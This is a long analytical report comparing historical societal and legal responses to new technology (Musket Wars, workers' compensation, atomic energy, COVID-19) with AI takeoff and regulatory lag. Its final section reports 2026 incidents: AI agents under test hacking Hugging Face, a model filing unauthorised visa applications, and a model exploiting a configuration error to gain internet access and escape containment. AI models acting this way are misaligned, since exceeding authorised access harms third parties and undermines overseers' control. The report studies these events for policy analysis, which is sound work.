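By the early 1830s, about ten years after Hongi's voyage, other tribes had bought muskets and were roughly a match for the Ngāpuhi. In 1832 the Waikato tribes drove back a Ngāpuhi war party. In the South Island, the Ngāi Tahu suffered terrible defeats before they obtained muskets and became much harder to beat.

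Many people had died or lost land before the balance was reached. Keane puts deaths from direct and indirect causes at around 20,000, and NZHistory gives a total population of perhaps 100,000. Both figures are uncertain, and the deaths were spread over decades. Tribes that had lost land often never recovered it, because a colonial court later recognised the boundaries of 1840. On the Chatham Islands, the Moriori had no time to arm before two Māori groups invaded in 1835 and conquered them.

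The wars had other causes besides muskets. Potatoes produced more food per hectare than the traditional sweet potato, and women and slaves could grow them, which left men free to fight for longer. NZHistory's *End of the wars* summarises the historian Angela Ballara's view that the wars were part of a much older pattern of rivalry and revenge. Muskets presumably made existing quarrels far more destructive.

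### What made the difference

Prior information helped less than one might expect. Japan had it and did almost nothing until Perry arrived. China learned through defeat, and even then Wei Yuan's sound advice had little effect for nearly twenty years. Information seems to have helped most after the shock, when a government already wanted to act and needed to know what would work.

Having time to respond mattered, but a society could waste it. Japan used its years after 1853 to quarrel, buy weapons and replace its government, and no foreign power tried to conquer it in the meantime. China wasted the fourteen years it had without a major foreign war after 1842. The tribes that Hongi attacked in 1821 and 1822 had almost no time. His later targets were saved because he could not attack everyone at once.

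The effect of political unity is harder to judge because Japan was less centralised than China when the crisis began. Its divisions may have helped at first, since Satsuma and Chōshū could experiment while the shogunate hesitated. But Japan needed a single government to abolish the domains, impose new taxes and pay for the translations. Its leaders reached agreement on one partly through a civil war that could have turned out much worse.

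Societies caught up mainly through their ability to copy the stronger technology. A tribe could match its rivals within a few years because it could buy muskets and learn to use them. Japan had to learn to make the machines, and it took about thirty years to become a major exporter of manufactured goods. The Yir Yoront could use steel axes without making them, but they stayed dependent on the people who made them.

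### How far the cases apply to AI

These cases can't isolate the effect of technology, because foreign trade, conquest, missionaries and civil war came with it, and disease later reduced the Māori population far more than the Musket Wars had. There are also only four cases, and societies destroyed quickly left fewer records, so the cases historians know well may make adaptation look easier than it was.

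A hard takeoff would leave far less time than these societies had. None of them rebuilt its institutions or restored a lost balance of power within months. The technology they were copying also changed fairly slowly. A musket bought in 1831 was much like one from 1821, so a tribe that bought enough of them could catch up. If AI capability were doubling every four months, a country that took a year to copy the leading system would finish when the leader's newest system was eight times as capable as the copy. If every later copy also took a year, the gap would never close. Deliberate ways to gain time might therefore matter more than they did for Japan.

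People would have one advantage over the Japanese of 1853, because they would have built the AI themselves and could study earlier versions before a much stronger one appeared.

The greatest difference from an AI takeoff is probably that the stronger side in each of these cases was human. Perry wanted ports, coal and trade, all of which Japan could supply. Traders in New Zealand wanted pigs and potatoes. Foreign powers also competed with one another, so the Dutch were willing to help Japan build a navy, and Wei Yuan hoped to use some foreigners against others. People could bargain in much the same way with a company or government that controlled a very powerful AI. An AI that acted for itself might have no use for anything people could offer.

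## How long laws and governments take to respond

The shogunate signed a treaty with Perry less than nine months after he arrived, but Japan took another seventeen years to rebuild its government. Governments often react to new technology quickly at first and then slowly. An official makes a statement within days or months, a law follows a year or several decades later, and more time passes before anyone can punish a company for breaking it. The response lag is the time between a capability jump, or its first demonstration, and a working institutional response. Its measured length depends on which of these steps one counts as the response.

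### Ogburn's half-century

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named this kind of delay "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture, such as tools and factories, from the laws and customs that help people live with it. He argued that material culture usually changes first, leaving people badly adjusted to it until laws and customs catch up.

His most detailed example was industrial accidents in the United States. When most people worked on farms or with hand tools, serious accidents were fairly rare, and an injured worker could sue an employer for negligence. In the nineteenth century, judges gave employers three defences. A worker could lose the case if he had known the job was dangerous when he took it, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if his own carelessness had contributed to it.

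Workers' compensation replaced these lawsuits with fixed benefits for any injury at work, whoever was to blame. Germany had such a system by 1884. Fishback, an economic historian, lists nine American states that passed general laws in 1911. By 1921, 42 of the 48 states had a law in force, but Mississippi had none until 1948.

Ogburn dated the end of the lag to about 1915, when nearly all the highly industrial states had passed laws on workplace accidents. The start was harder to date because nobody had counted accidents in the early factories. About 3.5 million American men worked in industry, trade and transport in 1870. If accidents killed one in a thousand of them each year, roughly the rate in 1913, about 3,500 died annually. Ogburn thought this was more than enough to justify a law and dated the need for one to between 1850 and 1870, which gave a lag of about half a century.

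The starting date depends on a judgement about how many deaths should make a legislature act. Choosing 1890 would give a lag of 25 years from the same facts. The sociologist C. Wright Mills complained in 1959 that people who talk about cultural lag present their opinions about what should have changed as measurements of time. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the hypothesis altogether, partly because its supporters use selective examples.

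Critics also object that Ogburn's theory of cultural lag treats technology as the sole driver of change. He did think most modern change began with machines, but he accepted that religion or science could change first, and he blamed some delays on politics, such as most state legislatures meeting only every two years. Still, machines alone can't explain when workers' compensation laws passed. German and American factories used similar machines, yet Germany passed its law about 27 years earlier.

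*The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) gives more weight to what employers, workers and insurers stood to gain. Between 1900 and 1911, the number of states with general laws weakening employers' legal defences rose from 7 to 23. State supreme courts also heard about three times as many cases on workplace accidents outside the railways. Employers could no longer predict what an accident would cost them, so many came to prefer a fixed scale of payments. They could also recover some of the cost by paying non-union workers less. Workers got better insurance than they could buy themselves, and insurers got more business.

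The laws spread quickly only once most of the groups able to block them expected to benefit. The growth of dangerous industries is also part of this explanation, so Ogburn was right that machines created the problem.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments find it difficult to shorten the lag by regulating a technology while it is still new, for reasons the British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote his argument that people know too little about a young technology's harmful effects to justify controlling it, and that by the time they do know, control "has become costly and slow". In 1900, for example, a city could easily have limited cars, but few people would have known why it should. By 1950 the reasons were clearer, but people had arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

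*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real but that governments often overcome it. Governments allowed millions of polluting cars onto the road, then made manufacturers clean them up. Estimated American deaths from coal-fired power station pollution fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Regulators could do this partly because they understood how the pollution harmed people, even when the machines producing it were new. They have also done fairly well where the danger is concentrated in a few facilities with competent operators, as in nuclear power.

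Regulators have more trouble when scientists have only just discovered how a harm comes about, when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology has so many uses that it is hard to define. All of these apply to AI to some extent. However, companies train the most capable models in a fairly small number of large data centres, which helps regulators.

Letting a technology spread and repairing the harm afterwards works only if nothing collapses in the meantime and the harm is still reversible. A hard takeoff might leave nobody able to repair it.

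Collingridge advised people to expect mistakes and to prefer technologies they can still correct. In Genus and Stirling's account, this includes keeping several options open and favouring many small units over a few very large ones. For example, a hospital that keeps enough staff who can work without its AI system can switch the system off if it proves unsafe. Keeping these staff costs money every year and may never prove useful, so hospitals under financial pressure will be tempted to stop.

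### Why policy changes in bursts

No state had a lasting general compensation law in 1910, and most had one by 1920. Political scientists have found the same pattern in many other areas. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call it punctuated equilibrium, meaning long periods in which policy hardly moves, broken by short periods of large change.

Their explanation is that governments, like people, have limited attention. Specialists in agencies, committees and interest groups can handle thousands of issues at once, mostly out of public view, and they tend to make small adjustments. Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time. When an issue reaches them, people who had no part in the old arrangements get involved and often want to change those arrangements.

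American crime policy changed in the late 1960s, when press coverage of crime, public concern and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures of attention again moved independently, and specialists went back to managing the issue.

The way people picture a technology also affects how long governments take to respond. As long as Americans associated nuclear power with economic progress and expertise, a small group of specialists and officials controlled nuclear policy. They began to lose that control when opponents got people to think about accidents and environmental damage.

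The event that starts a burst can be small. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to dropping grains of sand on a pile, where one more grain may do nothing or cause a landslide. The theory is therefore poor at forecasting, as is Granovetter's model of crowds. Baumgartner and colleagues say attention from Congress and the president is necessary for a major change but doesn't guarantee one.

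An average response lag is a poor predictor of what a government will do next. A government might ignore AI for five years and then pass several laws in five months. Much depends on whether somebody has already written a good bill, as it did after Sputnik.

### The atomic bomb

*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that the idea of cultural lag had lost much of its standing among scholars by the middle of the twentieth century, but briefly came back into use with the arrival of atomic power. The revival is easy to understand, because in August 1945 most people learned in a single day of a weapon that no law or treaty had been written to control.

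The United States had built the bomb in secret. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make. It cost about $2 billion, and only a few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman knew very little about it as vice president. He received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after becoming president.

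In June a group of the project's scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, warned that other countries would soon be able to build bombs too, and that using one on Japan without warning would make an international agreement harder to reach. In July, War Department lawyers drafted a bill to control atomic energy at home. A few people had been able to prepare, but secrecy had kept the public and nearly all of Congress out of the discussion.

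An American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. In a statement announcing the attack, Truman said he would ask Congress to consider creating a commission to control atomic power in the United States. Six days later the government published a technical history of the bomb's development, which told the public far more about the science than most people had expected.

Gallup found that month that 85% of Americans approved of the bombing, but there was also a good deal of fear. On 18 August the editor Norman Cousins published an essay, "Modern Man Is Obsolete", arguing that nations could no longer safely keep their full independence. That autumn, scientists from the project's laboratories formed a national federation and went to Washington to lobby, which few of them had done before.

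The War Department's bill reached Congress on 3 October, and the House committee at first held one day of hearings on it. Many scientists objected because the bill set harsh penalties for breaking secrecy and allowed military officers to run the new commission, and their protests stalled it. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets. Congress then strengthened the secrecy rules in McMahon's bill and gave the military a formal advisory role. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, just under a year after Hiroshima. The act gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and restricted information so tightly that the United States stopped sharing most of it with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. The civilian commission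 took over on 1 January 1947.

### The failure of international control

Diplomats had begun almost as quickly. The United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy in November 1945, and the General Assembly created one in January 1946 in its first resolution.

In March an American committee proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Because no country would be allowed its own plant, inspectors would not have to work out whether a national plant was secretly serving a weapons programme. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN commission on 14 June. He added that countries that broke the rules must be punished and that no government could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the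 system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then discuss controls. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected.

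The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, almost 23 years after Hiroshima. Britain, France and China had also tested bombs by then. The treaty came into force in March 1970.

Congress had a much easier task than the UN. The government already owned the mines' output, the factories and the bombs, so there were no private companies or customers to object. A draft law was ready. Nearly everyone wanted some kind of commission, and they argued mainly over who should run it. Once Congress voted, everyone in the country had to obey. The Act also let the United States keep all its bombs.

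Nobody could impose a decision on the United States and the Soviet Union, and each feared that the other would cheat. The Soviets might have kept building in secret if the Americans had destroyed their bombs first. If the Soviets had let inspectors in first, the Americans would have learned about Soviet industry while keeping their monopoly on the bomb. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he would probably not have accepted any offer that the American Senate could approve. Historians still disagree about whether a more generous plan might have changed his mind.

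The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required far less of the two superpowers. The five countries that had already tested nuclear bombs could keep them in return for a promise to negotiate on disarmament, and the other members agreed never to get any. Both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. As with workers' compensation, the parties that could have blocked an agreement accepted one when they expected to gain from it.

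Legislators regulating AI lack most of the advantages Congress had when it legislated on atomic energy in 1946. Private companies own the leading AI systems, and hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots by the time legislators voted on the first major AI laws. International control of AI poses much the same problem Baruch faced with atomic weapons, but software would be harder for inspectors to count than bombs.

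### From ChatGPT to enforceable law

The table lists separately a government's first official move, the law, and the date when officials could start to enforce it. Times run from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 for the AI cases and from the bombing of Hiroshima for the nuclear ones.

| Response | First official move | Law or treaty | In operation or enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control of atomic energy | Truman's statement, 6 August 1945: same day | 1 August 1946: 12 months | 1 January 1947: 17 months |
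| International nuclear control | Three-nation declaration, 15 November 1945: 3 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1 July 1968: almost 23 years | 5 March 1970: over 24 years |
| Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT | Regulator's order, 30 March 2023: 4 months | No new law needed | Immediately: 4 months |
| China's rules for generative AI | Draft, 11 April 2023: 4 months | July 2023: 7 months | 15 August 2023: 8 months |
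| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021: 19 months *before* ChatGPT | In force 1 August 2024: 20 months | Powers over general-purpose models, 2 August 2026: 44 months |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Governor's order on generative AI, September 2023: 9 months | 29 September 2025: 34 months | 1 January 2026: 37 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025: 27 months | December 2025: 37 months | Due 1 January 2027: 49 months |

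Italy responded quickly because its data protection authority already had the power to act. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing privacy and the lack of an age check, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after making changes. But an existing law only helps with the problems it covers, and European privacy rules gave the regulator no way to ask whether a model might help someone design a weapon.

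The EU started early and ran into Collingridge's dilemma. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mostly sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing. Chatbots have too many uses to fit this scheme well, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Companies have had to follow those rules since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's duties for high-risk uses take effect even later.

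California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a less strict one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has a broadly similar law. Congress has not passed a comparable law, and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.

Legislators can delay the date a law takes effect after they have passed it. Colorado passed an act against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, the state postponed it.

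The final column is a best case because it gives the date when officials could act, and they would still have to hire experts, investigate and win in court. The starting date is also debatable. OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, in June 2020. If we count from then, the EU took 74 months to reach enforcement instead of 44.

### How much a capability grows during the lag

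A law comes into force in a different world from the one in which people first asked for it. If a capability doubles every T months and the response takes L months, it grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/T)

A 12-month lag contains one doubling if the capability doubles every twelve months, so it grows twofold. With a doubling time of seven months it grows about 3.3-fold, and with four months, eightfold. The same formula can be applied to the lags in the AI cases:

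| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Italy's order) | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 20 months (EU AI Act in force) | 3.2 times | 7.2 times | 32 times |
| 44 months (EU enforcement powers) | 13 times | 78 times | 2,048 times |

These factors describe a measured quantity, such as a model's time horizon, and do not directly measure harm. If the time horizon grows from one hour to eight, that is no reason to expect eight times as much damage. Damage might not increase, or it might increase very little until models can carry out a whole cyberattack unaided, and then increase a lot.

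The damage a nuclear war could do grew enormously between 1946 and 1968, although no country used a nuclear weapon in war during those years. The world had fewer than ten warheads in 1946 and nearly 40,000 in 1968, about a 4,000-fold increase, or twelve doublings at roughly 22 months each.

Growth during the lag most directly affects laws that set a numerical threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. As companies train larger models, more models cross this threshold, including some that are no longer close to the most capable. Better training methods may also let a dangerous model stay below it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, so it is the kind of correctable rule Collingridge recommended.

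The formula assumes that the doubling time stays the same. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when AI progress would start to accelerate without any growth in human labour or training compute. By their rough estimate, each extra point on a capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and the recent figure has been around 9%. So AI is not yet speeding up its own development enough to sustain an acceleration, but they think the effect has been getting stronger. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

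If a capability's doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through a 12-month lag, the capability would grow about 23-fold over the lag instead of eightfold. It would double one and a half times in the first six months and three times in the second.

### Whether institutions have become faster too

One reply is that people have always worried that change would outpace institutions, yet institutions have kept getting better at responding. Scientists noticed the threat to the ozone layer before it did widespread harm, which nobody could have done in 1850. News now crosses the world in seconds, and governments employ far more experts than they did in Ogburn's time.

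The speed of responses to industrial poisons seems to support this. Matches made with white phosphorus, which destroyed factory workers' jawbones, appeared in about 1830 and were still legal in much of the world until around 1912. Radium paint, which did similar damage to the women who painted watch dials with it, came into use in about 1914 and was no longer used by about the 1960s. The response time fell from more than 80 years to about 50.

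But the comparison depends on the country. Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872, after about 42 years, which was faster than the later response to radium. Two hand-picked examples also can't establish a trend.

The AI cases partly support the reply. Governments now notice new products quickly, and regulators with existing powers can act within months, as Italy's did. China wrote new rules for generative AI in less than eight months, though its government faces little opposition and mainly wanted to control what chatbots say. But democracies have not become faster at making new laws. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 in twelve months, while the EU took twenty months after ChatGPT's release to bring into force an Act it had already drafted, and California took almost three years.

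Institutions would also need to speed up by as much as the technology does. Suppose a government cuts its response lag from 24 months to 12 while the doubling time of a capability falls from 12 months to 4. The capability would then grow eightfold before the government responds, up from fourfold.

Slow government can sometimes hold a technology back. An airline can't carry passengers in a new aircraft until a regulator has certified it, so a slow regulator delays the aircraft. Cunningham and colleagues expect that political and regulatory constraints could slow the deployment of AI substantially in the same way. Such delays protect people only where the rules require permission in advance. A company that develops a more capable model and uses it internally usually needs nobody's permission, so development continues while the government delays.

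## Whether accidents and early warnings lead to action

Governments tend to change policy in bursts, and an accident can set one off. Some people who worry about AI therefore hope for a warning shot, a limited accident or near miss that reveals a larger danger before it arrives. Disasters have led to many safety laws, but most accidents change very little, and political scientists have spent decades studying why.

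### What turns an accident into a law

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon carried out 247 interviews with people in and around the US government. He concluded that officials come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood changes, for example after an election, usually independently of one another. A large change becomes likely when somebody brings all three together. Kingdon called the opportunity to do this a policy window and found that it usually closes soon, so it helps to have a law drafted before one opens. He also thought that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself and mostly strengthens a worry that officials already had.

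Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public and officials learn of the event at nearly the same time, so officials can't quietly settle the matter first.

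Birkland found that similar amounts of damage could have very different political effects. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for better preparation. Few people did the same after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed how much relief to pay.

Advocates of new legislation were in a strong position after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The tanker ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Television viewers saw the dying birds, the source of the oil was clear, and environmental groups were well organised. Congress had also been arguing about an oil spill law since the mid-1970s, largely over whether it should override stricter state laws. President Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep their own rules, on 18 August 1990, less than 17 months after the spill.

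An accident is most likely to change policy if the harm is visible, people agree on the cause, a proposal is ready and an organised group is pushing for it. Even then, opponents may block the change. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Connecticut. Four months later, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

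The size of the harm also affects the response, though not in proportion. A truck bomb at the World Trade Center killed six people in 1993, and the government's response was modest. After terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people in 2001, Congress took about six weeks to pass broad surveillance powers, many of which the Justice Department had asked for years earlier.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how gradual an AI takeoff would be, and Yudkowsky used the 2001 attacks as an example. He said that a disaster need not be preceded a year earlier by one a tenth as bad, and that even if it is, the world may react to the two in completely different ways. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing fits his second point well. Small accidents can fail to prompt action, and an accident large enough to prompt it may itself be a catastrophe.

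### The first months of COVID-19

COVID-19 is a good test because governments had many warnings and every reason to act on them. The main events of early 2020 were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 20 January | Chinese officials confirm that it spreads between people |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan, a city of 11 million |
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency |
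| 31 January | The United States announces a ban on most foreign travellers who have recently been in China |
| Early February | The main American public health agency, the CDC, sends out test kits, many of which don't work |
| 23 February | Italy seals off eleven towns |
| 25 February | A senior CDC official warns Americans that disruption to daily life may be severe |
| 29 February | American regulators let more laboratories use their own tests |
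| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 16 March | The White House asks Americans to avoid groups of more than ten |
| 19 March | California orders its residents to stay at home |
| 23 March | Britain announces a lockdown |

The WHO's declaration was an alarm that governments had agreed on in advance, but it did not oblige anyone to take any particular action. The White House did not ask Americans to change how they lived until 46 days later. The shortage of tests made it harder to persuade a sceptical public, because officials could find few cases.

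The delay led to many more deaths because the virus was spreading so fast. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them about fivefold (2^(7/3) ≈ 5). Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University estimated how many deaths an earlier response would have prevented. They fitted a model of the epidemic to reported cases, deaths and movements between American counties, then ran it again with the same fall in transmission starting a week earlier. In the version they released in May 2020, starting a week earlier prevented about 36,000 deaths in the model by 3 May, or 55% of the total, and starting two weeks earlier prevented 83%.

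These estimates come from a model and assume that people would have stayed at home just as willingly a week earlier, when far fewer had died. Some people who avoided infection that spring would also have caught the virus later. Still, infections were doubling, so it is hard to believe that an earlier start would have saved only a few lives.

Taiwan's response to COVID-19 shows that a government could act on the early signs. Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and recorded seven COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. It had suffered badly from SARS, a related virus, in 2003, and had set up a command centre for the next epidemic. Being an island also helped, but Taiwan had learned from an earlier outbreak, and people hope an AI warning shot would make similar learning possible.

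### The vaccines as a counterexample

The American company Moderna and government scientists settled on a vaccine design within two days of seeing the virus's genome. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, the day the White House asked people to stay apart. American regulators authorised a vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December, eleven months after the genome was published. The previous fastest new vaccine, for mumps, took about four years in the 1960s.

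This remarkable response relied heavily on earlier work. Researchers had spent decades on vaccines made from messenger RNA, and some had already worked out how to stabilise the key protein of a related virus. Governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work, so companies could build factories during the trials. Almost everybody stood to gain, and the companies could make a lot of money. A lockdown requires people to give something up, so politicians find it much harder to order.

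Designing the COVID-19 vaccine took two days, but testing and approving it took most of the year. In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky complained that regulators had kept to their leisurely pace and that rich countries lost interest in building more vaccine factories once they had enough doses. He thought that people who warn of a danger like to imagine everyone adopting their favourite policies once it arrives. In his view, the world had panicked about the pandemic, but governments had reacted in their own ways and never discussed many of the measures he wanted.

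That description fits the years after 2020 better than 2020 itself, when governments paid for vaccines on a scale that few people would have predicted. The WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025 and postponed the difficult question of how to share samples and vaccines. That August, the US health department cancelled about $500 million worth of messenger RNA vaccine projects.

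### Whether the pandemic resembles an AI takeoff

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the COVID-19 pandemic was a bad sign for how society would handle a slow takeoff. People who prefer a slow takeoff expect it to give society time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. She pointed out that governments had all of these opportunities with COVID-19. They had seen SARS, but most did not prepare for another virus like it. They could have stocked up on masks and tests in February. As late as March, some articles still said the virus was no worse than flu. She concluded that unless institutions improved before general AI arrived, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

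Matthew Barnett replied that the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, because the virus had no effect on most people's lives until it suddenly dominated them. In a slow takeoff, he argued, AI would already be doing a great deal of important work before the most dangerous period, and its effects would be as obvious as cars are to anyone who goes outside. Another reader objected that the danger of pandemics had been just as obvious after bird flu, swine flu and Ebola.

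Krakovna partly agreed with Barnett. She thought the response after the virus appeared was a better guide to a takeoff lasting months, and the poor preparation beforehand was a better guide to a slow one. But she doubted that familiarity would make people concerned. She said that if every home had a robot, some people would take the danger more seriously, while others would point out that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

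Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, thought the risk from AI differed in kind from the pandemic. Most institutions took about two months to react to the virus, which was too slow for a pandemic but would be quick enough if people had several years to respond. People can also try to prevent a dangerous AI from being built, while nobody can prevent every new virus. He expected AI systems to keep misbehaving for much the same basic reasons as they improved, so developers could learn from the weaker ones.

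Shah's first argument depends on having those years. In a takeoff lasting two months, institutions that reacted as fast as those of 2020 would begin to act only as it ended. He also conceded that AI might never cause a crisis that makes governments hurry, and that people might respond to warning signs by addressing a narrower problem than the risk of extinction. Events in 2026 tested that worry fairly directly.

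### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 agents had taken part.

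The event was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow. Its timing fitted Birkland's definition less well, because the public learned what had attacked Hugging Face about a week after the attack ended. Some later cases took much longer to come out, and they couldn't focus anyone's attention until they did. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that an Anthropic model under test had sent the State Department one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, the company had only detected the incidents in late September.

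Members of Congress reacted within days. On 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack. AI company employees also signed a public letter that month. The letter was not binding, but it showed that some people pressing for change worked in the industry.

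The companies then stopped some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company had teams of agents try to escape from their test environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

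OpenAI also confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company was unhappy with how well the model kept to what users had authorised.

### The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee make sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and companies that ignore it face no penalty.

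The same week, a campaign group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). At that hearing, on 30 September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley argued that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause.

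Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials on 4 October. Five days later, after the Anthropic incidents became public, it told AI companies they must promptly disclose incidents and repair the damage. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) presents this as a more active stance by the administration. The force said reporting was not optional, but its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement.

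Agencies with existing powers went further. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas (legal orders to hand over information), according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI for allegedly breaking consumer protection laws.

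On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days after it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while the two companies were competing hard for business customers. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra was the first public OpenAI model to reach the company's "high" level for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The delay may well have produced a safer model, but it held the technology back only briefly.

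On 3 December the accord's signatories met US officials and accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists 31 December for an internal team and an outside auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. By the January deadline, the companies will also "aim" for a board committee to review their compliance.

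### Which responses were binding

The table sorts these responses, as they stood in early December 2026, by legal force and by whether anyone had begun them before July.

| Response | Legal force | Outcome so far | Begun before July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | None | OpenAI's longest known pause lasted weeks | No |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Newer model released after 50 days | No |
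| White House accord | None | First deadlines at the end of December | Partly |
| Order to report incidents | Unclear, with no stated penalty | Announced on 9 October | No |
| FTC subpoenas | Compulsory | Investigation under way | Possibly |
| Lawsuits against OpenAI | A court could impose limits or penalties | Filed in September and October | They rely on older laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Binding if Congress passes it | In committee | No |
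| FRONTIER Act | Binding if Congress passes it | Under revision | Yes |

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump had already ordered a voluntary scheme in June for the government to examine advanced models before their release. The law firm thought the accord moved in the other direction, towards letting companies police themselves.

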